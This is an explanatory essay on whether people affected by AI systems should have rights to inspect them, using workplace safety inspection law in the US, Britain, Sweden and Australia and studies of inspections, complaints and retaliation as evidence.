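# Should people affected by AI systems have the right to inspect them?

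## Inspection rights at work and who holds them

An inspection right is a legal power to examine a place, system or record without the owner's consent. Governments hold most of these powers, and labour inspectorates, the public bodies that enforce workplace law, use them daily. In some countries workers also have inspection rights, which allow a colleague or union official to walk through the plant, read safety records and question staff, in some places without waiting for a government inspector. Several of the laws that give workers these rights date from the 1970s.

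Unions and some legislators now want to extend workplace inspection rights to AI systems. Employers use these systems to set shifts and the pace of work, lenders use them to score applicants, and public agencies use them to check benefit claims. An affected party is a person or group whose work, income, health or legal position an AI system influences, or the body that represents them. Affected parties can rarely examine the system itself. In February 2026, New South Wales passed a law that lets union officials require a business to help them inspect its software for suspected safety breaches. SafeWork NSW, the state's labour inspectorate, oversees this power.

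The case for letting affected people inspect AI systems depends on whether they would find harm that regulators and other examiners miss, and whether lawmakers could contain misuse. A union might treat a safety visit as a recruiting trip, a rival firm might send someone to learn trade secrets, and repeated visits can wear an employer down whether or not anything is wrong. Workplace safety law has the longest record on both questions.

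### Who examines, and what they examine

Several kinds of examiner might look into an AI system or a factory. A regulator can use the authority of the state to compel entry and punish violations, but it has few staff and many premises to cover. An auditor hired and paid by the company may know the technology well and see much of it, but only what the company agrees to show. An outside researcher, such as an academic or a journalist, chooses the questions and can publish the answers, but usually has no power to demand anything and works with whatever the public can access.

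Affected parties already know what happens to people on an ordinary working day, including days when no visitor is expected, while the other three have to find this out. But affected parties often lack technical training, and they have a stake in the result. People can combine these roles. For example, a union may bring in an engineer, who examines the machine as an expert but on the union's authority. What the owner must legally show depends on whose authority the examiner is using.

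Inspection rights also differ in whether they apply to the developer, which builds the AI system, or the deployer, which uses it on other people. Suppose a software developer sells a scheduling program to a warehouse operator, the deployer. The operator chooses the productivity target and decides whether a supervisor can override the program. The developer decided how the program predicts the time each task takes. If the schedules leave people exhausted, the fault may lie with either firm or in how their choices combine. The warehouse staff deal with the operator every day and may not know the developer's name. Factories have a similar split between the employer who runs a press and the manufacturer who designed it, and safety law has mostly directed workers' inspection rights at the employer.

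### Police patrols and fire alarms

The usual terms for this kind of choice come from political science. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) responded to the complaint that the US Congress neglects its duty to supervise government agencies, and distinguished two forms of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress itself looks for wrongdoing by examining a sample of what agencies do. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list the typical methods as reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings, and describe the approach as centralised, active and costly. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and raise the alarm when something hurts them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms. On patrol, Congress spends most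 of its time on conduct nobody objects to and still misses whatever falls outside the sample. An alarm directs its attention to a grievance somebody already has, and those who raise the alarm bear much of the cost.

The scheme also applies to workplaces, with the labour inspectorate in place of Congress and employers in place of agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal labour inspectorate, reported in the Federal Register (2024) that it carried out about 34,000 inspections in fiscal year 2023 and that the law covers more than 8 million employers. At that rate, an average employer would be visited roughly once every 235 years. OSHA does not spread its visits evenly, so a dangerous plant can expect one sooner, but no plausible increase in staff would let it patrol workplaces regularly.

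Alarms work only if somebody notices the danger. A worker can see and report a missing machine guard, but may not know about an odourless solvent until it makes them ill, so a hotline is of little use against the solvent. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore counted access to information and standing to challenge decisions among the procedures that make up an alarm system. An inspection right is one such procedure, since it lets people look before they have proof. But it moves them closer to patrolling, with the burdens that brings. Alarms also sound more often where people are organised and confident, so a lack of complaints from a workplace without a union may mean that it is safe or that nobody there dares to complain.

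### Detection and entitlement

Supporters of inspection rights tend to treat two arguments as one, though they need different evidence. One is that affected parties should inspect because they will detect more hazards and breaches, which is distinct from preventing the harm these cause. This is a factual claim and could be false. If workers' representatives found only what government inspectors would have found anyway, the money spent on their inspections would do more good in the inspectorate's budget.

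The other argument is that people are entitled to examine what governs them, however good they are at it. The Australian Council of Trade Unions, in a submission to a review of the country's safety laws (ACTU (2026)), starts from the premise that healthy and safe work is a fundamental human right. That premise alone does not establish a right to inspect, because a right to a safe workplace is a right to a result, which a government could in principle deliver entirely through its own officials. The argument also needs the premise that people exposed to a danger should not have to take their safety on trust. People who think elected governments already act on workers' behalf will resist this step. The usual reply is that inspectors seldom come, which is again a factual claim, so the argument from entitlement depends on facts more than its defenders sometimes acknowledge.

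The two arguments also lead to different laws. A law meant to detect problems should give the right to whoever finds the most, who could well be a travelling specialist with no personal stake, and should cover any record that helps. If the aim is instead to honour an entitlement, the right has to belong to the people the system affects, even if they inspect it badly, and it need only cover what affects them. Most existing workplace laws are a compromise between the two.

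### The parts of an inspection right

Laws that promise workers "access" can differ in seven main ways. The holder is the person or body that may inspect. The trigger is what must happen first, such as an accident or a suspicion, although some rights need no trigger. Notice is the warning that the owner gets. Scope is the set of places, systems and records open to the holder, and the powers on site are what the holder may do there, such as look, copy, measure, film or speak to people alone. Follow-up is what the holder can do with a finding, from writing to the employer to halting production. The last is the remedy for refusal, which matters because an employer who can refuse without consequence can treat the right as a mere request.

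### Accompanying an inspector: the United States

The mildest of these rights, known in the United States as the walkaround right, applies only during a government inspection. Under section 8(e) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a representative of the employer and a representative authorised by the employees may each accompany an OSHA inspector during a physical workplace inspection. The employees' representative cannot start an inspection or issue orders, but can point things out and help the inspector hear from workers who might not speak freely to an official.

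Who may serve as the employees' representative has been disputed for half a century. OSHA's 1971 regulation required the representative to be an employee of the firm, unless the inspector judged an outsider, such as an industrial hygienist or a safety engineer, reasonably necessary. In a 2013 letter to the steelworkers' union, OSHA said that workers without a collective agreement could choose someone from a union or a community organisation. A business association sued, and in 2017 a federal district court in Texas held that the letter contradicted OSHA's own regulation. But the court also found that the Act itself allowed OSHA's reading, because Congress had required only that employees authorise the representative. OSHA withdrew the letter that April.

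The 2024 rule, which OSHA published in the Federal Register, closed the gap by changing the regulation so that the employees' representative may be an employee or a third party. The inspector must still agree that there is good cause for a third party to attend and that the person is reasonably necessary to an effective and thorough inspection. Relevant reasons now expressly include experience with similar hazards or workplaces, and language skills. The inspector stays in charge, settles disputes over who represents whom, and can send away anybody who disrupts the visit. Employers may keep outside representatives out of areas that contain trade secrets. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group for low-wage workers, welcomed the rule in a statement, *On OSHA's Updated Worker Walkaround Rule*, because workers could now bring somebody they trust.

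Employers objected to the rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber v. OSHA* (2024) case page says it admits union organisers, activists, plaintiffs' lawyers and even competitors to private worksites, and cites organisers who had said openly that access to non-union firms was the attraction. The employers' complaint, which the National Association of Manufacturers published, adds that any two employees could name an unlimited number of outsiders, and that the rule takes property in breach of the Fifth Amendment. The organisers' remarks support the worry about organising. The claim about unlimited outsiders is harder to reconcile with the rule's text, because the inspector decides whether a named representative may enter.

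The walkaround rule took effect on 31 May 2024 and remains in force. In July 2026 the Chamber still listed its suit in a federal court in western Texas as pending. OSHA did not appear to be preparing a repeal either. Its regulatory plan of that month, summarised in Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* (2026), contains 30 proposals, many of them deregulatory, but does not include the rule. However, *Walk Like a CSHO* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, reported in February that federal OSHA had made little or no use of the revised rule. There has therefore been little opportunity to see whether it improves inspections, as OSHA predicted, or leads to abuse, as employers feared.

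States that run their own inspectorates must have rules at least as effective as the federal one, and OSHA gave them six months to comply. Michigan and Kentucky adopted matching rules, according to Sidley, while a proposal in Washington state stalled. California published a draft in February 2026 and revised it in July. According to the National Law Review's *Cal/OSHA Opens Comment Period on Proposed Modifications to 'Walkaround Rule'* (2026), the revised version would require only outsiders who are neither employees nor union representatives to pass the good-cause test. The inspector could also limit whom the representatives talk to during the visit.

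The federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, covers an employer's refusal to admit the workers' representative in the same provision as a refusal to admit the inspector. In either case, OSHA can ask a court for a warrant, and since a 1980 rule change, *Obtaining Warrants on an Ex Parte Basis and Prior to Attempting Entry*, it can do so without the employer being heard. The representative cannot seek a warrant. If OSHA decides the dispute is not worth taking to court, the inspection either goes ahead without the representative or does not happen. California's inspectorate has conceded that employers may refuse entry more often if they dislike the person accompanying the inspector.

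### Inspecting without an inspector: Great Britain

In Britain, the *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977*, in force since October 1978, allow a trade union that the employer recognises for bargaining to appoint safety representatives from among the employees. Where reasonably practicable, representatives must have two years' experience with the employer or in similar work. They may inspect the workplace once every three months after giving reasonable written notice, and more often if the employer agrees.

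A representative may inspect again before the next routine inspection is due if working conditions change substantially, such as when new machinery arrives, or if the national inspectorate publishes new information about a hazard. A representative may also inspect after a notifiable accident, a case of notifiable disease, or an injury that keeps somebody from normal work for more than three days. After any of these three events, the representative may enter other parts of the workplace as far as necessary to find the cause.

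During an inspection, the representative can talk to employees in private, and the employer must provide facilities for this, although managers may be present in the workplace. Representatives may read and copy the documents that safety law obliges the employer to keep, apart from the health records of identifiable people. The employer must also give them other information they need for their work. There are exceptions for national security, personal information without consent, material prepared for litigation, and disclosures that would substantially injure the business for reasons unconnected with their effect on health, safety or welfare. The last exception does not let an employer withhold a fact merely because disclosing it would reveal a danger and so cost the business money.

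Since 1993 the Regulations have also required employers to consult representatives in good time about the health and safety consequences of planning and introducing new technologies. The wording does not exclude scheduling algorithms, though the drafters almost certainly did not have them in mind.

The British right gives representatives little power to act on what they find. They can complain to the employer, but they cannot order a repair or stop a machine. The Regulations let them go to an employment tribunal over paid time off but not over a blocked inspection, which the inspectorate handles. The right also depends on union recognition. In 1996 Parliament gave other workers elected representatives, who have rights to information and consultation but no right to inspect. The Regulations do protect the volunteers who serve as representatives. None of their functions imposes a legal duty,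 so nobody can sue them for missing a hazard.

The representative can come from outside the workforce only where the employees are members of the actors' union Equity or of the Musicians' Union. Performers move from one short engagement to the next, so few would stay in one place long enough to serve.

### Entering other firms' workplaces: Sweden and Australia

Sweden makes general use of safety representatives from outside the firm, whom Britain allows only for performers. Small firms are where it is hardest to find a volunteer, and often hardest to confront the owner, so the Work Environment Act lets a union appoint a regional safety representative to workplaces where it has a member and there is no joint safety committee. Committees are compulsory from 50 employees, so in practice regional representatives cover smaller firms. They have the same powers as in-house representatives. They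 can see the documents they need and ask the employer to correct a fault, and if the employer does nothing, they can ask the Work Environment Authority to decide.

In Australia, union officials from outside a workplace can inspect it if they hold a permit. According to WorkSafe Queensland's *Workplace entry by WHS entry permit holders*, they must complete an approved training course and hold entry permits under both industrial and safety law. The states legislate separately but mostly follow a common model, and SafeWork NSW's *Guide to workplace right of entry* (2025) gives the details for New South Wales. To investigate, a permit holder must reasonably suspect, before entering, a breach of safety law that affects a worker whom the union is entitled to represent. The suspicion can be based on a complaint, a news report or something the official saw from the street. The worker must be eligible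 to join the union but need not be a member.

An official with that suspicion can arrive unannounced during working hours. The official must give written notice as soon as reasonably practicable after entry, unless notice would defeat the purpose of the visit or cause unreasonable delay in an urgent case. Once inside, the official may inspect any work system, plant or substance relevant to the suspected breach, consult workers, copy directly relevant documents and warn anyone in serious and immediate danger. Access to employee records, or to documents held by someone other than the employer, requires at least 24 hours' notice. SafeWork NSW says these other holders may include the designers, manufacturers and suppliers of equipment, who may have records of safety tests. In the law of physical workplaces, this is the closest equivalent to inspecting an AI system's developer as well as its deployer.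 It still requires a suspected breach at a particular workplace, so an official cannot use it to review a manufacturer's products in general.

The permit holder cannot decide whether the employer broke the law or order a remedy, but anyone who turns a permit holder away without a reasonable excuse risks a financial penalty. SafeWork NSW's examples of unreasonable excuses include a supervisor who wants the official to come back tomorrow when the manager is in, and an employer who first demands the name of the worker who called. Either side can ask for an inspector or go to the state's industrial tribunal. According to the Australian Payroll Association, the tribunal has held that permit holders have no right to consult workers confidentially, though an employer who insisted on listening in, and so frightened workers into silence, might be obstructing the visit. In Britain, the Regulations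 provide for representatives to talk with workers in private.

Australian states have recently moved in opposite directions on unannounced entry and evidence-gathering. In November 2024, Queensland began requiring permit holders to give 24 hours' notice before investigating a suspected breach, unless the risk is immediate or imminent. It also repealed provisions, due to begin in January 2025, that would have let them take photographs, videos and measurements and conduct tests, as NGIQ's *Important changes for Queensland's health and safety representatives* explains. New South Wales kept unannounced entry and, from 13 October 2025, gave its permit holders much the same recording and testing powers. Greenwood (2026) notes in *Recent Changes Made to the Rights of WHS Entry Permit Holders* that the state now also lets an official investigate a different breach they come to suspect while on site.

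That last change considerably broadens what a complaint allows an official to inspect. Under the old wording, a complaint about ventilation allowed an inspection only of ventilation. Now the official can also investigate other breaches they reasonably suspect, provided those breaches also affect a relevant worker. This helps detection, since people who complain do not always know about the most serious problem at their workplace. It also makes a complaint more useful as a pretext for a wider inspection.

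### Ordering a fix or stopping work

The strongest rights let workers act on what they find. Australian health and safety representatives, elected by each work group from its own members, can inspect their workplace and accompany a government inspector, much as British and American representatives can. They can also issue a provisional improvement notice, which is a written instruction to fix a breach of safety law, and direct their colleagues to stop unsafe work. Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025), which most of the country has enacted with variations, sets out both powers.

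Representatives may use these powers only after completing approved training, according to FairWorkMate's *Health and Safety Representative (HSR) Powers Checker*. The employer pays for the course. Before issuing a notice, a representative must consult the person responsible for the breach. The notice is provisional because the recipient can ask for a government inspector, who may confirm, change or cancel it. A representative can direct workers to stop work only if there is a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. Queensland specified in 2024 that a notice to stop work goes only to workers, according to Master Builders Queensland's *Changes to the WHS Act*. A representative there therefore directs colleagues to stop work and does not direct the business to halt operations, though the practical effect may often be the same.

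Queensland law goes further for coal mines, under a separate 1999 statute. Miners at each site elect their own representatives, and the mining union also appoints a few full-time industry safety and health representatives after a ballot of its members. These industry representatives can enter any part of any coal mine in the state on reasonable notice, examine its documents, and order the operator to suspend operations if they believe the risk is unacceptable. The operator can ask the chief inspector of coal mines to review the order.

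| Right | Holder | Trigger | Notice | Scope and powers on site | Follow-up | Remedy for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US walkaround right | Person whom employees authorise; an outsider needs the inspector's approval | A government inspection | None of its own | Accompanies the inspector; employer may bar outsiders from trade-secret areas | Informs the inspector | Agency may seek a warrant |
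| British safety representative | Employee whom a recognised union appoints | None for a three-monthly inspection; accident or substantial change for extra ones | Reasonable, in writing, for routine visits | Workplace, statutory documents, private talks with staff | Representations to the employer | Inspectorate enforces |
| Swedish regional representative | Union appointee from outside the firm | None, if the union has a member there and the firm has no safety committee | Usually by arrangement | Workplace and necessary documents | Can take a demand to the authority; can halt work in immediate, serious danger | Damages |
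| New South Wales entry permit holder | Trained union official | Reasonable suspicion of a breach | After entry; 24 hours for employee records and third parties' documents | Relevant systems and documents; tests, photographs, video | Suggestions to the employer | Court penalties; inspector or tribunal settles disputes |
| Australian health and safety representative | Worker whom the work group elects | None | Reasonable; none after an incident or in serious, imminent danger | Own group's workplace and hazard information | Improvement notice; direction to stop work | Regulator can send an inspector |
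| Queensland coal-mine industry representative | Union appointee, after a ballot | None | Reasonable | Any part of any coal mine, and its documents | Order to suspend operations | Obstruction is an offence |

Outside mining, Australian law gives the power to enter workplaces and the power to stop work to different people. Union officials can enter any firm where the union has eligible workers, but they can only make suggestions there. Elected representatives can stop work, but only in their own workplace. The division is understandable, whether or not legislators explained it this way, because representatives who stop work in their own workplace have to live with the consequences and visiting officials don't. Sweden is less cautious and lets regional representatives halt dangerous work until the authority rules. Queensland is also less cautious in mining, where a single misjudged risk can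 kill dozens of people at once.

That division is harder to apply when the hazard is an AI system. Warehouse staff are insiders to the deployer but outsiders to the developer, so a right like Australia's might let them stop using a schedule but not see how the software produced it. People who are not employees, such as rejected borrowers or benefit claimants, are outsiders to both. Each law in the table also relies on an existing group, either a union or colleagues, to choose who holds the right and vouch for that person. Borrowers rejected by the same scoring model do not know one another, so they have no such group to choose a representative.

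## What labour inspectors find alone and after complaints

Whether affected people would find harm that regulators miss depends partly on how much regulators find on their own. The clearest evidence comes from programmed inspections, in which a labour inspectorate chooses workplaces by its own criteria rather than in response to an accident or complaint. Some agencies choose some of these workplaces by lottery, which lets researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not inspected.

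### Randomly chosen inspections

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar workplaces that they had not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.1% to 17.7% for the fall in the injury rate and 8.3% to 51.3% for the fall in cost. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to lost jobs, lost sales or a higher risk of closing.

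Despite the study's title, its comparison group was not random. CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's research clearinghouse, explained why in its review of the study. The researchers knew which firms the lottery had picked but didn't have the full list of eligible firms, so they could not identify the ones that had not been picked. Instead, they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms the lottery had picked, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely. CLEAR rated the evidence as moderate, meaning that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

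The same three researchers then studied OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme, which used a lottery whose losers they could identify. The programme sends inspectors to workplaces outside construction with very high injury rates, typically two to four times the US average. According to a summary by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the research, the trial covered 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. At workplaces that the lottery picked, injuries serious enough to keep somebody off work fell by 3% on average over the year of the inspection and the next three years. Inspectors reached only about 80% of those workplaces, and at the ones they reached, the fall was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that researchers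 conventionally accept.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version of the trial, reports a larger effect than 3%. It found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two analyses treat workplaces that lost the lottery. OSHA inspected 24% of these anyway within the following three years, and the share inspected was about 56 percentage points higher among the winners. Dividing the 3% effect by that gap gives roughly 5% per inspection, though this crude correction still treats late inspections as if they were early. The published estimate also covers an extra year.

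The Californian result and the trial's are therefore closer than the figures of 9.4% and 3% make them appear. The confidence interval around the Californian estimate includes all the later estimates. The Californian study also counted compensation claims at single-site firms, whereas the trial counted injuries causing absence at some of the most dangerous workplaces in the country. A reasonable reading is that an unprompted inspection prevents between 4% and 9% of serious injuries for several years. An inspection under the programme cost OSHA about $3,400, so even on the cautious estimate the agency spent a little over $4,000 for each serious injury avoided, excluding what employers spent on repairs.

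These studies measure how many injuries inspections prevent, not how many hazards inspectors find. Injuries may have fallen because an inspector found a broken guard, or because a manager who feared a fine fixed other hazards. Nobody went back to count the hazards that inspectors had overlooked, so the trials cannot show how many were left for workers to find. They do show that regulators could improve without workers' help. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Anyone proposing new inspection rights has to compare them with this cheaper reform, as well as with the current inspectorate.

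### How few workplaces inspectors reach

Federal and state inspectorates together carried out about 79,000 inspections in fiscal year 2015, according to OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*. The country had more than 8 million worksites, so this was just under one inspection for every 100.

OSHA counted 30,273 federal inspections in fiscal year 2025, down from 34,625 the year before. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* summarises a 2026 report by the union federation AFL-CIO, which says that OSHA would need 191 years at its current strength to visit each workplace it covers once, compared with 84 years in 1991. That is about 0.5 inspections a year for every 100 workplaces. The AFL-CIO wants a bigger inspectorate and has reason to choose a striking number, but the figure is consistent with OSHA's own count if federal inspectors are responsible for a little under 6 million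 workplaces. State inspectorates cover the rest of the country's 12 million. Dividing federal inspections among all the country's employers, including those that states inspect, gives longer intervals, such as the 235 years implied by the 2023 figures.

OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* set a target of 20,855 inspections for fiscal year 2026, almost a third fewer than in 2025. The number of enforcement staff, in full-time equivalents, fell from 1,467 in 2023 to 1,176 in 2026. Programmed inspections will be cut most, because an agency with fewer inspectors must still respond to deaths and serious complaints. Programmed inspections made up 46% of federal inspections in 2025, and OSHA expects that share to fall to between 20% and 30% in 2027. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the agency is giving up much of its patrolling and will depend more on alarms.

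### Whether complaints lead to real hazards

A complaint inspection is a response to a report from a worker or a workers' representative. OSHA has changed its policy several times on how much effort to give these reports. In 1975, doctors found high levels of Kepone, a pesticide linked to liver damage and cancer, in the blood of about 70 workers at a company in Virginia. A former employee had already complained to OSHA, but the agency had given the complaint low priority and had not inspected. OSHA then began to inspect after virtually every complaint, even anonymous ones, and soon had a large backlog. This history comes from *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

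By 1979 GAO was criticising OSHA for the opposite fault, spending more of its resources on complaints than their quality justified. Smith (1986), in *Greasing the Squeaky Wheel*, tested this criticism on inspections from 1977 to 1979. Complaint inspections were about as productive in uncovering safety violations as those OSHA scheduled itself, and the complaints came from much the same mix of industries. In 1980 OSHA changed how it handled complaints in response to GAO, but Smith found that the change did not improve the yield of complaint inspections relative to scheduled ones. So workers' complaints, with little filtering, pointed inspectors to violations about as reliably as the agency's own criteria did. The comparison does not show that either method was good at finding violations.

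GAO's later figures are consistent with Smith's. In fiscal years 2000 and 2001, OSHA found serious violations, those with a substantial probability of causing injury or death, in 50% of 17,478 complaint inspections and 46% of 41,932 planned ones. GAO thought both rates were low because about half of the inspections found nothing serious. OSHA replied that many complaints concern construction sites, where a dangerous trench may be gone by the time an inspector arrives.

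According to the GAO report, inspectors following a complaint found serious violations slightly more often than those on planned inspections, even though OSHA's policy at the time limited complaint inspections to the subject of the complaint and anything in plain sight. But complaint inspections also took longer, an average of 29.7 hours compared with 18.1 for planned inspections. For every 100 hours of work, inspectors identified about 2.6 workplaces with a serious violation through planned inspections and about 1.7 through complaint inspections. Much of the extra time went on health hazards, which are more common in complaints and require inspectors to take samples and have them tested.

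Inspectors also found somewhat different problems after complaints. Seven of the ten safety standards they cited most often after complaints were also in the top ten for planned visits. But scaffolding rules ranked first on planned visits and 18th after complaints, while general rules on protective equipment ranked 26th on planned visits and sixth after complaints. This may mean workers notice things that OSHA's criteria overlook. It may equally reflect where the inspectors went, since an agency that plans many visits to building sites will find many scaffolding violations.

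### Screening complaints and punishing false ones

Since 1996 OSHA has sorted complaints mainly by how serious the alleged hazard is. It usually inspects if the hazard could kill or seriously injure somebody. It also inspects if a current employee, or an employees' representative, signs a written complaint that gives reasonable grounds to believe the employer is breaking a safety standard. It handles most other complaints through a "phone/fax investigation". An official tells the employer what the complaint alleges, and the employer investigates and sends back evidence, such as photographs or invoices, that the hazard is gone. The complainant can dispute the employer's answer and ask for an inspection.

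A phone/fax investigation took OSHA an average of 1.4 hours, which explains its appeal. In fiscal year 2025 the agency received 30,887 complaints and carried out 24,162 of these investigations and 6,664 complaint inspections, so roughly one complaint in five led to an inspection. OSHA proposes to extend this approach in 2027 by letting employers respond to certain complaints before it inspects. The method's weakness is that employers investigate themselves. According to internal audits that GAO reviewed, most of the audited offices had closed such cases without adequate evidence that the employer had removed the hazard. Of 52 OSHA officials GAO interviewed, 20 said their offices made no random follow-up visits.

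Anyone who knowingly gives OSHA false information risks a fine of up to $10,000, six months in prison, or both. GAO recommended that officials remind complainants of these penalties more often, and pointed to one state that made them sign a form with the penalties in bold type above the signature line. An official there said the form had halved the number of invalid complaints, but did not say how many valid ones it had deterred. Several OSHA supervisors worried about deterring valid complaints, and the Department of Labor rejected the recommendation because it did not want to discourage workers from asking for inspections.

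It is unclear how often people misuse complaints. About half of the officials GAO interviewed had received complaints from people who wanted revenge on an employer, often after losing their jobs, though GAO reported that this was infrequent. Some inspectors said it was not unusual for complaints to increase during contract negotiations, and one official recalled union workers filing several to gain leverage over an employer. A union official acknowledged that this happened but called it infrequent. Smith found no sign in data from the 1970s that unionised workers used complaints to gain leverage in negotiations. Other officials described firms that reported a competitor after losing a bid. Even so, 34 of the 52 officials said almost every complaint they saw deserved an inspection or investigation.

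Honest mistakes seem to be the more common problem. Of 20 front-line inspectors, 13 reported some or great differences between complainants' allegations and their own findings. One recalled that workers may complain about too few toilets and say nothing about a machine that could maim them. A penalty for lying doesn't prevent such mistakes, but training might, and so might a colleague who knows the safety standards and can look at the machine before anyone calls OSHA.

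### When workers are afraid to complain

Even a complaint system that screens well can only respond to the complaints it receives. In *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, Grittner and Johnson (2020) studied what happens when some workers have a strong reason not to complain, grouping US workplaces by county and industry. Groups with more serious injuries in one year generally had more complaint inspections in the next, as they should if complaints direct inspectors to dangerous workplaces. This pattern did not hold among groups with larger shares of Hispanic workers, because injuries rose with the Hispanic share while complaints fell.

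Many Hispanic workers live with or near people who could face deportation, so they may avoid any contact with government. They also have a specific reason to distrust safety officials. In July 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA staff called construction workers at a North Carolina air base to a compulsory safety meeting, then arrested those without legal status. Afterwards, complaints from North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers dropped substantially, while complaints from other workplaces hardly changed.

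Grittner and Johnson tested whether fear was the cause by studying Secure Communities, a programme under which local police shared the fingerprints of people they arrested with immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013, so the researchers could compare complaints before and after a county joined, in industries with many and with few Hispanic workers. Joining cut complaints by at least 18% where the whole workforce was Hispanic, relative to where none of it was. Serious injuries rose by at least 16% on the same comparison. The effects would be smaller in a workplace with a mixed workforce, because these figures compare the two extremes.

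*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) found more safety violations at the affected workplaces, but no evidence that injuries rose because experienced workers left. It concludes that employers most likely put less effort into safety once they realised that their workers would not report them. Neither effect appeared where a union represented the workers, perhaps because a union can pass on a complaint without revealing who made it.

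Fear of dismissal is more widespread than fear of deportation. Under the US doctrine of at-will employment, an employer can dismiss a worker for almost any reason. From the 1970s, courts in many states created an exception that forbids dismissing workers for reporting wrongdoing or claiming compensation after an injury. Some form of this exception existed in 15 states in 1980 and 42 in 1990. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared states before and after their courts adopted the exception, and found that workplace injuries and illnesses fell by 11% to 13%. The fall began the year after adoption and lasted for several years.

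Protections that state legislatures passed had less consistent effects and worked better where employers faced larger penalties. Federal safety law is weak in this respect. It forbids employers to punish workers who complain to OSHA but sets no fine for doing so. In a 1990 survey that Johnson, Schwab and Koval cite, fewer than 10% of OSHA's own inspectors said that workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

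The court-made exception protects compensation claims as well as complaints, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from better detection. When workers feel safe claiming compensation, each injury costs the employer more, which is a reason to prevent injuries whether or not anybody calls an inspector. A separate study, *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* by Bozos and colleagues, also found an improvement after states adopted laws that curb lawsuits meant to silence critics. Injuries fell at establishments in those states relative to the same firms' establishments in other states.

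If employers take more care when they expect workers to speak up, counting the violations found in complaint inspections will understate what complaints achieve, because the count leaves out hazards that employers removed before anyone complained.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation shows how patrols and complaints combine. The inputs are invented, except for the inspection rate, which is close to the US rate of a decade ago. Suppose a workplace has one serious fault that lasts all year. The inspectorate makes 0.009 visits per workplace a year, and an inspector on site has a 0.5 chance of spotting the fault. The chance of detection in a year is 0.009 × 0.5 = 0.0045, or 0.45%.

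Suppose that workers can also complain. There is a 0.05 chance that somebody reports the fault during the year, and the inspectorate acts on half of such reports and confirms half of those it acts on. Complaints then detect the fault with a probability of 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1.25%. If complaints and the inspectors' own checks detect the fault independently, the combined chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 0.0045) × (1 − 0.0125), or about 1.7% a year. Complaints nearly quadruple the yearly chance of detection, but the chance of detecting the fault within ten years is still only about 16%.

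| Assumption changed | Yearly chance of detection |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| Twice as many visits | 2.1% |
| Workers twice as likely to complain | 2.9% |
| Workers 18% less likely to complain | 1.5% |
| Inspectorate acts on one complaint in five | 0.9% |
| Nobody complains | 0.45% |

The result depends most on the assumed 5% chance that somebody complains. If that chance were below 1.8%, routine visits would find more hazards than complaints would. No study gives the true figure, because nobody records the hazards that go unreported. The chance must also vary greatly between hazards, and could be close to zero for a harmful setting in scheduling software.

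Some of the other assumptions bias the comparison between patrols and complaints. Treating visits as random understates how likely patrols are to find faults in dangerous workplaces. At a workplace that the inspectorate visits ten times as often as average, patrols alone would have a 4.5% chance of detecting the fault each year, far higher than the chance from complaints. Assuming that inspectors confirm only half of the reports is probably too pessimistic about complaints. GAO's similar figure of 50% includes complaints about hazards that never existed, whereas the fault in the example is real.

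A right to inspect could change two of these numbers. It could make complaints more likely, because people who are allowed to look around can find a hazard before it hurts them. It could also lead inspectors to act on more complaints. OSHA's policy is to inspect when an employees' representative signs a complaint that gives reasonable grounds, and people can give those grounds more easily after seeing the hazard.

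## What changes when workers' representatives take part in inspections

A workers' representative could make a fault more likely to be detected, either by bringing an inspector to the workplace or by helping the inspector notice the fault. Most of the evidence on both comes from the United States, where workers rarely accompany an inspector unless they have a union, so researchers have compared workplaces with and without unions. But unions do much more than take part in inspections. Morantz's *The Elusive Union Safety Effect* lists five ways they can influence safety: teaching workers about hazards, changing how carefully people work, pressing employers to remove dangers, increasing regulatory scrutiny and developing their own safety programmes. The American studies therefore measure the effect of unions as a whole, and none isolates the effect of the right to inspect.

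### Comparing workplaces with and without unions

Weil (1991), in *Enforcing OSHA*, compared union and non-union manufacturing workplaces in 1985. OSHA was more likely to inspect the union workplaces, and workers' representatives were more likely to attend the inspections. Inspectors also cited more violations there and imposed higher penalties. All of these differences were large. Weil (1992), in *Building safety*, argued that enforcement was stricter on union building sites too.

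These comparisons do not show that unions caused the difference. Dangerous work gives people a reason to form a union and gives OSHA a reason to visit, so union workplaces might attract more inspections even if the union did nothing.

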